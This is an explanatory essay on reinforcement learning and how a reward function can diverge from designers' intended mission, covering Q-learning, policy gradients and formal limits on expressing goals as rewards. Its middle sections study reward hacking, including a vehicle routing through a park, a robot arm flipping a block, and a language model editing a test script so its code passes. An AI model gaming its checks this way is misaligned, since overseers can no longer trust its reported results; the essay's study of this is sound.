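# How reinforcement learning agents maximise a utility function, and why the result can differ from the mission their designers had in mind

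## How does a reinforcement learning agent learn to maximise a utility function?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns by trial and error to act in whatever way gets it the highest numerical score. Researchers have used it to train programs that play board games and video games, move robot arms and drive simulated cars, and AI companies now use it to train the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. A designer writes a rule for assigning the score, and over many attempts the program learns what kind of behaviour scores well, without being shown the right answer.

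The score usually stands for a mission, something the designers want done, such as getting a passenger across town quickly. An agent can earn an excellent score and still fail the mission, even when every part of the learning procedure works correctly.

### The agent and its reward

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), a book-length survey of the field, describes a loop between an agent, which makes the decisions, and its environment, which is everything outside the agent. At each step, the agent observes the current state and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward.

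For an automated delivery vehicle, the state might consist of its position, its speed and the images from its cameras. The actions might be turning the wheel and pressing the brake or, at a higher level, choosing which road to take next. The environment includes the roads, the traffic and the people on the pavement. It also includes the vehicle's own engine and tyres, because the agent cannot change them at will.

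The agent chooses actions according to its policy, written $\pi$. A policy may fix one action for each state or give each action a probability, so that $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. The agent learns by changing this policy. One complete run, with all its states, actions and rewards, is called a trajectory, written $\tau$.

This arrangement is called a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that still matters. Unlike in ordinary planning, the agent usually doesn't know at first how its actions change the state or what rewards they bring. A textbook chapter by Poole and Mackworth, also titled *Reinforcement Learning*, treats the subject as decision-theoretic planning in which the agent isn't given this information.

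A single reward matters little. What counts is the total over a run, the return:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $r_0$ is the first reward, $r_1$ the next, and so on. The discount factor $\gamma$ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward more the further in the future it lies. All rewards count in full when $\gamma = 1$, and only the next reward counts when $\gamma = 0$.

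Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when a run has no end, and it also gives the agent a reason to reach rewards sooner. In an example from Murphy with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a single reward of 1 on arrival, an agent that arrives after 15 steps gets a return of 0.86, and one that takes 17 steps gets 0.84. The discount factor also sets how far ahead the agent looks. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, $\gamma = 0.95$ corresponds to a horizon of about two seconds, which might be enough for staying upright on a bicycle but is far too short for choosing between a ring road and a main street.

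Because roads and traffic are partly random, the same policy can produce a good run one day and a poor one the next. The agent's objective is therefore an average, the expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\,[\,G(\tau)\,]$$

$J$ is the average return over very many runs generated by the policy $\pi$. For the algorithm, a better policy just means one with a higher $J$.

### Return, utility and cost

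In decision theory, a utility function gives every possible outcome a number for how good it is. The rational choice is the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If an outcome is a whole run from start to finish and its utility is its return, then maximising expected return is the same as maximising expected utility. Murphy therefore calls the search for a policy with the highest expected sum of rewards an instance of the principle of maximum expected utility.

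*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) matches terms across several fields. The return of a trajectory in reinforcement learning is called its utility in utility theory. Control theory and motion planning use costs, which engineers try to minimise, so the return is the cost multiplied by $-1$. For example, an engineer who gives a vehicle a cost of 1 per minute and a researcher who gives it a reward of $-1$ per minute have set the same problem. In evolutionary algorithms, the closest term is fitness.

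So every reinforcement learning agent has a utility function, which its designers supplied when they wrote the reward, even if they did not think of it that way. (The claim that any goal can be expressed in this form is a conjecture called the reward hypothesis.) The designers might not endorse this utility function if they saw its consequences. For instance, a vehicle that gets $-1$ per minute is indifferent between a trip that always takes nine minutes and one that is equally likely to take six or twelve, but a passenger with a train to catch may prefer one to the other.

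Knox and colleagues write that even a perfect optimisation algorithm is "only as good as the performance metric it is optimizing". Different metrics rank policies differently, and the learning algorithm has access only to the ranking it was given.

The reward is a number the agent receives from outside at each step. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run. A value is the agent's prediction of a return, and it can be wrong. Most of what follows explains how the agent makes these predictions more accurate.

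### Q-learning

One way for an agent to find a policy with a high expected return, without knowing how the world works, is to learn to predict returns and then act on the predictions. Q-learning is the best-known method of this kind.

The agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for every pair of a state and an action. The estimate stands for the return it will collect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible from then on. Given correct estimates, choosing is trivial: in each state, take the action with the highest $Q$. Correct estimates, marked with a star, satisfy a consistency condition named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

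$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

The value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is the immediate reward, $R(s,a)$, plus the discounted value of the best action $a'$ in the next state $s'$, averaged over the states the agent might reach.

At the start the agent has only guesses, usually zeros, and the condition fails nearly everywhere. Q-learning repairs it one step at a time. After each action the agent looks up its old estimate for what it has just done. It then forms a fresher estimate from the reward $r$ that actually arrived, plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state. Finally it moves the old estimate part of the way towards the fresher one:

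$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\right]$$

The expression in brackets is the prediction error, how much better or worse things turned out than expected. The learning rate $\alpha$ is the fraction of this error that the agent corrects. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the estimate moves by half the error.

For small problems, the agent can keep its estimates in a table. Murphy notes that these estimates converge to the correct ones if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks on a suitable schedule. For problems with too many states to list, engineers replace the table with a neural network that computes $Q$ from the state. In 2015 a system of this kind, the deep Q-network, beat humans at various Atari video games from the screen image. With a network, convergence is no longer guaranteed and training can even diverge,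 but the rule for forming the fresher estimate stays the same.

### Three routes from A to B

For example, suppose a vehicle has to travel from A to B. Its designers want it to arrive quickly, so they give it a reward of $-1$ for every minute of travel. There are three routes. The ring road takes 12 minutes and the main street takes 9. A footpath through a park is just wide enough for the vehicle and takes 6.

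To keep the arithmetic short, treat the choice of route as a single action and leave out discounting. The run ends at B, so there is no later state to value, and the update shrinks to

$$Q(\text{route}) \leftarrow Q(\text{route}) + 0.5 \times \left[\,-\text{minutes} - Q(\text{route})\,\right]$$

All three estimates start at 0. On each trip the agent takes the route with the highest estimate. If routes tie, it takes the one on the largest road.

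| Trip | Route taken | Minutes | Q, ring road | Q, main street | Q, footpath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Ring road | 12 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Main street | 9 | −6 | −4.5 | 0 |
| 3 | Footpath | 6 | −6 | −4.5 | −3 |
| 4 | Footpath | 6 | −6 | −4.5 | −4.5 |
| 5 | Main street | 9 | −6 | −6.75 | −4.5 |
| 6 | Footpath | 6 | −6 | −6.75 | −5.25 |
| 7 | Footpath | 6 | −6 | −6.75 | −5.625 |

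On the first trip all routes look equally good, and the agent takes the ring road. It predicted a return of 0 but gets $-12$, so it moves its estimate halfway, to $-6$. The other two routes now look better because the agent has not tried them. By the third trip it has tried all three. Before the fifth trip the main street and the footpath through the park are tied. The agent takes the main street again, and the return is worse than predicted. (Breaking the tie the other way would only swap trips five and six.) From the sixth trip on, the agent always takes the footpath. Its estimate for the footpath approaches the true value of $-6$ but never falls below it, so neither of the other routes overtakes it.

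The agent has tried the ring road once, and its estimate of six minutes for that route is still badly wrong. The error doesn't affect its choice, because Q-learning only needs estimates good enough to identify the best action, even if those for the other actions stay rough.

Nothing went wrong by any measure the agent has. Its predictions improved, and its final choice is optimal for the reward that the designers wrote. The update rule contains a reward, some estimates and a learning rate, but no term for pedestrians, the law on driving in parks, or what anyone had in mind when they asked for speed. Better cameras would not help. With them, the agent might detect every walker on the path, but a walker would enter the calculation only as a possible delay. If the park grew so crowded that the footpath took ten minutes, the agent would go back to the main street because that route would be a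 minute faster.

More training does not help. Another thousand trips would bring the footpath estimate closer to $-6$ and leave the choice where it was.

### Exploration

The agent in the table found the footpath partly by luck. An untried route has an estimate of 0, which is better than any real trip, so each route looked attractive until the vehicle had driven it. Suppose a street festival had blocked the park on the third trip and the footpath had taken 20 minutes. The footpath's estimate would have dropped to $-10$. The agent would then have alternated for a while between the two roads and settled on the main street, whose estimate approaches $-9$ and stays above it. It would never have entered the park again, so it would not have discovered that the footpath normally takes six minutes.

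An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate can get stuck like this after one bad day. The remedy is exploration, which means sometimes taking an action that does not look best in order to learn about it. The simplest scheme, called $\epsilon$-greedy (epsilon-greedy), takes a random action with some small probability $\epsilon$ and the apparently best one otherwise. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, the vehicle would pick a route at random on one trip in ten, so it would take the park footpath about once in thirty trips. One ordinary six-minute trip would raise the footpath estimate from $-10$ to $-8$, above the estimate for the main street, and the agent would then go back to using the footpath permanently, except for occasional random trips by road.

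This kind of random exploration is crude because it ignores how bad an action looks. Boltzmann exploration instead chooses each action with probability proportional to an exponential of its estimated value. Murphy compares the two methods on a choice between two actions. When the estimates are nearly equal, at 4.9 and 5.1, $\epsilon$-greedy with $\epsilon = 0.1$ chooses the weaker action only 5% of the time, while Boltzmann exploration chooses it 45% of the time. When the estimates are 1 and 9, $\epsilon$-greedy still chooses the weaker action 5% of the time, while Boltzmann exploration almost never does.

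Exploration matters to the designers' problem because it turns up options they did not think of. In the festival version of the story, a less thorough agent ends up driving on the main street, which is what everyone wanted, and a more thorough one ends up in the park. Outside a simulator, the agent has to carry out an option to try it, so it can learn that the footpath takes six minutes only by sending a vehicle down it.

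### Credit assignment

The earlier example treated a whole route as one action, but a real drive consists of thousands of small decisions, and much of what makes it good or bad becomes clear only at the end. When a trip lasts minutes or hours and the main feedback is whether the car arrived, it is hard to tell which decisions deserve the credit. This is called the credit assignment problem, and Knox and colleagues identify it as one of the challenges of writing rewards for driving.

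Q-learning passes value backwards from a reward to the earlier steps that lead to it. Murphy works through an example in which an agent moves up or down a column of five cells. The run ends when the agent reaches the top or bottom cell, and only the bottom cell gives a reward, which is 1. All estimates start at 0, the discount factor is 0.9, and the learning rate is 1, so each update replaces the old estimate.

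In the first run, the agent wanders until it steps into the bottom cell. That last step, down from the cell just above the goal, is now worth 1, and all the earlier moves are still worth 0. In the second run, the agent moves down from the middle cell into a cell where a move worth 1 is available, so the move down from the middle cell gets a value of $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. In the third run, the move down from the cell above that gets a value of $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. The values spread up the column by one cell per run, and soon every cell has an arrow pointing the right way.

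This takes three runs with five cells, but it can take a very long time with a drive of several thousand steps. Until the agent first reaches the goal by accident, there is no reward to pass back. Designers are therefore tempted to add smaller rewards along the way, for getting closer to the destination or for keeping up speed, which is called reward shaping. It speeds up learning, but Murphy warns that in general it can also change which policy is best.

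The same column of cells shows that the discount factor is part of the specification. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the agent heads straight for the goal, because every extra step reduces the value by a tenth. From the middle cell, moving down is worth 0.9 and moving up only about 0.73. With $\gamma = 1$ both moves are worth the same, since either way the agent can still reach the goal eventually and collect its 1. A designer who rewards only arrival and forgets to discount therefore gives the agent no incentive to be quick. The reward of $-1$ per minute in the three-route example favours faster trips with or without a discount, though a heavy discount makes the incentive weak. At $\gamma = 0.5$ per minute, the six-minute and twelve-minute trips have returns of about $-1.97$ and $-2.00$.

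### Policy gradients

Q-learning learns values and derives its policy from them. Another family of methods leaves out the detour and adjusts the policy itself. The policy is typically a neural network with adjustable parameters, written $\theta$ (theta), that turns a state into a probability for each action. The agent completes a run, looks at how well it went, and shifts the parameters so that the actions it took become more likely if the result was good and less likely if it was bad. The oldest algorithm of this type, REINFORCE, uses the update

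$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in which to change the parameters to make the action taken at step $t$ more probable. The return from step $t$ onwards, $G_t$, determines how far the parameters move and whether they move in that direction or the opposite one. $G_t$ excludes earlier rewards because an action cannot affect what has already happened. The step size $\eta$ (eta) is the learning rate, and the sum covers every step of the run.

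In the three-route example every return is negative, so this update makes the route the vehicle has just taken less likely. It still works on average, because it pushes down the probability of the ring road twice as strongly as that of the footpath. But the updates are noisy, so practitioners usually subtract a baseline, such as the average return, so that a route becomes more likely only after a better-than-usual trip.

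The policy starts by choosing each route with probability one third, and the baseline is the average return of $-9$. Each route has one adjustable number, its preference, and the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the preferences. A trip along the footpath returns 3 more than the baseline. With a step size of 0.1, the update raises the footpath's preference by 0.2 and lowers the other two by 0.1 each, which raises the probability of taking the footpath from 33% to 40%. From the same starting point, a ring-road trip returns 3 less than the baseline, and the probability of taking the ring road falls to 27%. A trip along the main street matches the baseline and changes nothing. After enough repetitions, this different method also leads the vehicle into the park.

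Many modern algorithms combine the two families. In an actor-critic method, one part of the system (the critic) learns to predict returns, and another (the actor) uses those predictions as a running baseline for policy-gradient updates. This lets the agent learn before a run ends.

AI developers use the same principle to train language models on graded tasks. The model's answer is the action, a grader gives it a numerical score, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely.

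The algorithm does not have to find the best possible policy. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses "optimising" for any search that tends to move towards policies with a higher score, wherever it stops. "The agent maximises its utility function" describes the direction in which training pushes the agent, and leaves open whether the trained agent itself seeks reward.

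### Mission, reward and behaviour

In the footpath case, the mission, the written reward and the learned behaviour are all different. The mission is to get to B quickly while driving as a sensible person would, which takes for granted that the vehicle stays out of parks. The written reward is $-1$ per minute, and the learned behaviour is driving along the footpath through the park. *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, a policy brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws the same distinction between the task a designer wants done, the proxy objective the designer specifies, and what the system does.

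Much confusion comes from failing to distinguish the reward, the mission and the agent's behaviour. Saying that an agent "did what it was told" means that its behaviour matched the reward, while saying that it "failed" usually means that its behaviour did not match the mission. Both can be true of the same trip. In the three-route example, the behaviour fits the reward perfectly, but the reward does not match the mission. In other cases the reward matches the mission but the behaviour departs from the reward, for instance because training stopped too early, and that requires a different fix.

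Researchers describe the gap by imagining a second reward function, the true reward, which would rank behaviour as the designers would on reflection. It is usually not written down. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats it as unknown to the agent and, in practice, too complex to codify exactly. The agent instead trains on a proxy reward, a stand-in that the designers could write.

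Reward hacking occurs when an agent "performs well" by the proxy reward used in training and "poorly" by the true reward, in the words of *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026). It is clearest when researchers can compute both rewards. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a test environment in which a language model solves arithmetic puzzles by writing code, the proxy is 1 if a test script passes, and the true reward is 1 if the solution is correct. The model can edit the test script, and a run that scores 1 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward counts as reward hacking. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) uses multiple-choice exam questions, some of which come with a hint. On those questions, the proxy rewards the answer in the hint, while the true reward is given for the correct answer.

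The word "hacking" is a little misleading, because it suggests a break-in, or at least intent. The vehicle in the park didn't break into anything or understand that there was anything to get around. Another name for it, specification gaming, has the same drawback. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one example, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm learned to flip the red block upside down instead.

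"Reward hacking" and "specification gaming" mean the same thing in practice, though usage varies. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) first equates them and then lists specification gaming as one of six kinds of reward hacking.

Krakovna and colleagues blame the misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. They add that someone who builds learning algorithms has reason to be pleased with the flipped block, since it shows that the algorithm can find an unexpected way to a high score. The flipped block is a problem for the person who wanted a stack of blocks.

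A proxy need not list everything the designers value in order to be safe. Skalse and colleagues show this with a robot that cleans a house with three rooms. Suppose that the true reward is 1 for each clean room. If the proxy pays 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and forgets the kitchen, no harm can come of it: whenever one cleaning plan beats another on the proxy, it is at least as good in truth. If the proxy pays for the attic alone, this breaks down. It ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, and the true reward ranks them the other way round. Skalse and colleagues call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ on which they disagree in this way:

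$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

The three routes fit the pattern. Suppose the designers, if asked, would count driving through the park as equivalent to a 100-minute delay. Then the true returns are $-9$ for the main street, $-12$ for the ring road and $-106$ for the footpath. The proxy gives the two roads the same returns as the true reward does, but it ranks the footpath first instead of last.

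Hackability is only a warning. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* points out that knowing a pair of rewards is hackable isn't enough to tell whether the trained policy is good or bad. The agent that encountered the festival on its first visit to the park had the same hackable reward as the other agent in the table, but it stayed on the main street from then on.

Identifying reward hacking requires a threshold for performing "poorly" on the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes using the performance of a reference policy, meaning an existing, acceptable way of behaving, such as typical human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that reference policy, which is roughly what makes it a reasonable proxy. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

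This test gives the result we would want for the vehicle. Ordinary drivers take the main street or the ring road, where the minutes and the true reward agree exactly, so a designer who checked $-1$ per minute against records of human driving would have found no problem. The trained vehicle earns a true reward of $-106$ where a driver on the main street earns $-9$, so it is reward hacking by a wide margin. However, the verdict depends on the choice of reference. Compared with a courier who already cuts through the park on a motorbike, at greater risk to the people in it, the vehicle might count as an improvement.

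## Can a mission be written as a reward function at all?

The vehicle in the park had a badly chosen reward, which its designers can fix only if a better one exists. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004 that one always does. According to his reward hypothesis, any goal or purpose can sensibly be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives at each step.

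Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out five conditions under which the hypothesis holds. These conditions concern what the designers want rather than how the agent learns. Some ordinary travel missions break one of them. The designers can often fix this by giving the agent more information, such as a clock, but not always.

### Three meanings of "fast"

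Even "get there quickly" can express several different preferences. Suppose there are two routes to the same place. Route 1 always takes 20 minutes. Route 2 crosses a drawbridge and takes either 10 or 30 minutes, with equal chance.

Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, describe two traditional ways to reward speed: a constant penalty for every step until arrival, and a discounted reward of 1 on arrival. A passenger whose train leaves in 25 minutes might instead want to arrive before it leaves.

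| Reward | Route 1 (20 minutes) | Route 2 (10 or 30 minutes) | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 per minute | −20 | −20 | Tie |
| 1 on arrival, discounted at 0.95 per minute | 0.358 | 0.407 | Route 2 |
| 1 for arriving within 25 minutes | 1 | 0.5 | Route 1 |

The middle row is surprising. Arriving after 20 minutes is worth $0.95^{20} = 0.358$, but an even chance of arriving after 10 minutes (worth 0.599) or 30 minutes (worth 0.215) is worth 0.407 on average. The agent prefers the gamble because arriving ten minutes earlier adds 0.240, while arriving ten minutes later subtracts only 0.144. A designer who adds a discount to make the agent hurry therefore also makes it favour gambling on its arrival time, probably without meaning to.

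### The axioms behind a single number

Bowling and colleagues start from the designers' preferences and ask when numbers can represent them. The designers compare lotteries, which are sets of possible trips with a probability assigned to each trip. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed four axioms for such comparisons.

Completeness means that the designers have a view on every pair of lotteries, either preferring one or being indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if they rank the tram at least as high as the bus, and the bus at least as high as the ferry, they also rank the tram at least as high as the ferry.

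Independence means that mixing the same third possibility into two options doesn't change which one the designers prefer. If they prefer the tram to the bus, they must also prefer "tram on heads, walk on tails" to "bus on heads, walk on tails", no matter how biased the coin is.

Continuity means that for any three outcomes ranked from best to worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Suppose the designers prefer a 9-minute trip to a 12-minute trip, and a 12-minute trip to a crash. Then there must be some probability of a crash, perhaps a tiny one, at which they are indifferent between a certain 12-minute trip and a gamble that ends in either a 9-minute trip or a crash.

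Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries as the preferences do. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, like a temperature scale. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) conclude that a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself. Two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank policies in the same order.

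People do break these axioms. A passenger might choose a certain 20-minute tram over a train that takes 10 minutes nine times out of ten and an hour otherwise. If a strike then creates a 90% chance that neither service will run, the passenger might switch to the train, since they will probably be stranded anyway. The strike gives both options the same 90% chance of failure, so under the independence axiom the choice should not change. The economist Maurice Allais made a puzzle of this kind famous. Bowling and colleagues reply that their result concerns which goals someone can rationally state, not how people behave.

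### From one utility to a sum of rewards

The four axioms give a utility to a whole trip, but a reinforcement learning agent gets its rewards one step at a time. Designers could define the reward for each step as the resulting change in the utility of the trip so far. The rewards would then add up to the utility, and the hypothesis would hold trivially. But such a reward may depend on the whole trip so far, so computing it may require remembering all of it. The learning methods described earlier need a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action.

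For this Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, which they call temporal $\gamma$-indifference. Its effect is that utility has to take the form

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here $t \cdot h$ is a trip that begins with the step $t$ and continues as $h$. The step has a reward $r(t)$ and a discount $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1, neither of which can depend on what comes afterwards. Putting the same step in front of two different trips therefore multiplies the gap between their utilities by $\gamma(t)$. Bowling and colleagues proved that a Markov reward exists exactly when the preferences satisfy all five axioms.

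To test the three versions of "fast" against the axiom, suppose a five-minute wait at a level crossing is added before both a 10-minute trip and a 25-minute trip. At $-1$ per minute, the trips' total rewards differ by 15 with or without the wait, so the axiom holds with $\gamma = 1$. With the discounted reward on arrival, the wait multiplies the gap by $0.95^5$, which the axiom also permits.

The deadline fails this test. Without the wait, both trips get the passenger to the train on time, so the gap is 0. With the wait, the trips take 15 and 30 minutes and only the shorter one is on time, so the gap is 1. Multiplying 0 by a discount can't produce 1. So if the state contains only the vehicle's position, no reward function can express "be there within 25 minutes", even though the preference is sensible.

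### What counts as a task

Abel, Dabney and colleagues had already asked, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), what a designer might mean by a task. They imagine a designer who can convey a task to a learning agent only through rewards. The designer might have in mind a set of acceptable policies. She might instead rank policies from better to worse, leaving some pairs unranked, or rank trajectories, for instance by how soon they reach the destination and whether they do so safely. Abel and colleagues proved that each of these three kinds of task includes some that no Markov reward can express.

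In one of their examples, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, no matter which, but the state records only its position. Another example has two decisions, and a travel version of it is easy to check by hand. A vehicle drives two legs, and on each it can take a toll road or a free road. The designers want it to use the toll road exactly once, on either leg. The rewards for the toll and free roads are $a_1$ and $b_1$ on the first leg, and $a_2$ and $b_2$ on the second.

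The acceptable plans earn $a_1 + b_2$ and $b_1 + a_2$. The unacceptable plans earn $a_1 + a_2$ and $b_1 + b_2$. Each pair has the same total, so the two acceptable plans can't both beat the two unacceptable ones, whatever the four numbers are. Discounting the second leg makes no difference. Recording in the state whether the vehicle has already paid a toll solves the problem, because the reward on the second leg can then depend on the first.

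Some of the other counterexamples are less worrying. In one, Alice accepts a policy but rejects another that differs only in what Bob would do in a place he never reaches. Bowling and colleagues rule out such preferences from the start because the two policies produce identical trips.

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that determines whether a suitable reward exists. For a set of acceptable policies, it first computes how often each policy is expected to visit each state, with later visits discounted. It does the same for the "fringe", the policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single action. A policy's expected return is the sum, over all states, of these discounted visits multiplied by the state's reward. Requiring all acceptable policies to tie, and to beat every fringe policy by at least a margin $\epsilon$, therefore places linear constraints on the unknown rewards.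 Linear programming then finds the rewards that make $\epsilon$ as large as possible. If the largest $\epsilon$ is above zero, the algorithm returns those rewards. Otherwise, no suitable reward exists. The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

They ran this on random sets of policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some sets could not be expressed by any reward function, and the share of such sets rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets of policies don't resemble missions much, so the experiment gives little idea of how often a real mission would be inexpressible. The algorithm also needs a complete model of the environment and a list of the acceptable policies, and designers who had both would hardly need reinforcement learning.

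The problem disappears under a much weaker definition of a task. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) notes that if a task is just one fixed policy, some Markov reward always makes that policy optimal. For example, the designers could give a reward of 1 for each action the policy would take and 0 for any other. But they would have to know the right action in every state beforehand. Skalse and Abate prefer to treat a task as a ranking of all policies, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best one. The reward then also has to correctly rank the policies that training might actually produce.

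### Adding a clock

The deadline is easy to write as a reward once the state includes the minutes elapsed. The reward is still a single number, 1 for arriving within 25 minutes and 0 otherwise, and it depends only on the current state and action.

Ávila Pires and colleagues generalise the clock to what they call stock, a running total of the rewards so far. Suppose the designers care about some function $f$ of the final total. Without discounting, the reward for a step is the change it makes in $f$:

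$$\tilde r_{t+1} = f(C_{t+1}) - f(C_t)$$

where $C_t$ is the stock at step $t$. When these rewards are added up, the intermediate terms cancel, and what remains is $f$ at the end minus $f$ at the start.

For instance, a passenger who finds long trips disproportionately unpleasant might assign each trip a penalty equal to the square of its minutes. Route 1 then has a penalty of 400. Route 2 has a penalty of 100 or 900, which averages 500, so the passenger prefers the steady route. The matching reward is $-1$ for the first minute, $-3$ for the second, $-5$ for the third and $-39$ for the twentieth. Ordinary Q-learning can use this reward as long as the agent can tell how much time has passed.

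Much of the argument about risk depends on this extra information. Skalse and Abate proved that the return of one Markov reward can't be a curved function of the return of another when the discount factor is 0.5 or above. The function can change only the zero point and the unit. This excludes the standard formulas for risk aversion in economics, which are all curved. Intuitively, whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already gained or lost.

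However, Silver, Singh and colleagues write in *Reward is enough* (2021) that a single reward signal can represent "risk-seeking or risk-averse utilities". The two claims are compatible because Silver and colleagues allow the reward to depend on the whole history, while Skalse and Abate's theorem covers rewards that depend only on a state that includes no running total.

Adding a clock to the state does not let a reward capture every attitude to risk. Ávila Pires and colleagues also proved that no reward can reproduce an objective that isn't the average of some function of the total, even with the stock in the state. A penalty on variance is an example. Suppose designers score a route by its mean time plus its variance, with lower scores being better. A route that always takes 30 minutes scores 30. One that takes 20 or 30 minutes with equal chance has a mean of 25 and a variance of 25, so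 it scores 50. The designers would have to choose the first route, although the second is never slower.

This breaks independence. The designers prefer a certain 20 minutes to a certain 30, but when a half chance of 30 minutes is mixed into both, they prefer the certain 30 to an even chance of 20 or 30. Bowling and colleagues discuss a variance penalty as a violation of the axiom on time, which a richer state can repair. In their example, the richer state makes the desired policy optimal, but it can't repair the whole ranking. Still, anyone who sees how the penalty ranks these two routes may decide that the preference is at fault rather than the reward.

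The average time of the slowest tenth of trips is a more sensible objective of this kind. It also isn't the average of a fixed function of each trip, but Ávila Pires and colleagues show how to find the best policy for it by choosing a suitable starting value for the stock and then solving an ordinary expected-utility problem.

### Conflicting aims

Silver and colleagues are mainly interested in a different hypothesis from Sutton's, which is that maximising reward is enough to produce perception, language, social intelligence and the other abilities of intelligent beings. Their main example is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of $+1$ for a win, $-1$ for a loss and 0 before the end. It discovered new openings and learned to play safe when ahead, although nobody rewarded it for either. This is good evidence that a simple reward can produce complex behaviour, but weaker evidence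 that a mission can be written as a reward function, because the rules of Go already specify what counts as winning.

For missions with several aims, Silver and colleagues suggest a weighted combination of them. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that fixed weights rule out some reasonable compromises. Suppose a taxi can drive in three ways, which we score out of 10 for speed and for saving battery. Driving fast scores 10 and 0, driving slowly scores 0 and 10, and driving moderately scores 4 and 4. With weights that add up to 1, the moderate style always gets 4, while the better of the two extremes gets at least 5. No choice of weights makes the taxi drive moderately, even though a designer who wants neither score to be very low would choose that style.

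Skalse and Abate proved in general that a combination of several expected returns reduces to one Markov reward only if it amounts to a weighted sum. Whether this rules out a single reward depends on what the designer wants to balance. If each individual trip should be tolerable on both counts, the lower of its two scores can serve as the trip's utility, and a reward for that utility exists once the state includes running totals of both scores.

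If instead the designer wants to balance averages over many trips, the objection stands. Fast driving alone and slow driving alone both have a worst average of 0. Tossing a coin before each trip to decide between them gives averages of 5 and 5. The mixture is better than either ingredient, which independence forbids. (A limit on an average, such as accidents per thousand trips, can break independence too.)

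Vamplew and colleagues also make an argument that doesn't depend on what a reward function can express. If electricity prices double, an agent that keeps separate scores for speed and battery use can adapt almost immediately, while one that has only ever received the combined score has to learn again.

Adding more state does not help when one aim has absolute priority. Suppose the reward function penalises a crash as heavily as a million minutes of delay. The vehicle will then accept an extra one-in-ten-million chance of a crash to save seven seconds, because that risk is equivalent to only six seconds of delay. A larger penalty reduces the risk the vehicle will accept to save seven seconds, but never to zero. If designers want any reduction in crash risk to outweigh any amount of time, their preferences violate continuity, and a single number cannot represent them.

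Designers can use a list of numbers instead. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on a 1954 result by Melvin Hausner. Without the continuity axiom, expected utility can still represent preferences, but utilities become lists compared entry by entry, like words in a dictionary. In the simplest case, a crash has utility $(-1, 0)$ and a safe trip has utility $(0, u)$. The expected first entry is minus the probability of a crash, and $u$ only breaks ties. The paper proves that, with suitable discounting, there is always one fixed policy that is best from every starting point, as with ordinary rewards.

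They acknowledge that aims which can never be traded off may be uncommon in practice, and that an ordinary reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. With a finite list of routes whose risks are known, a large enough crash penalty ranks them in the same order as strict priority would. I doubt many passengers want strict priority, since the vehicle would have to crawl at whatever speed was safest.

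### Values without a common measure

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) raises a different difficulty, with completeness. It draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on values that may have no common measure, such as happiness and justice. A transport authority might have to choose between faster buses for thousands of commuters and a service to a few isolated villages, and find that neither is better. The authority need not be indifferent, since an indifferent authority would choose the commuter buses if they became one minute faster, and this one might still find neither better.

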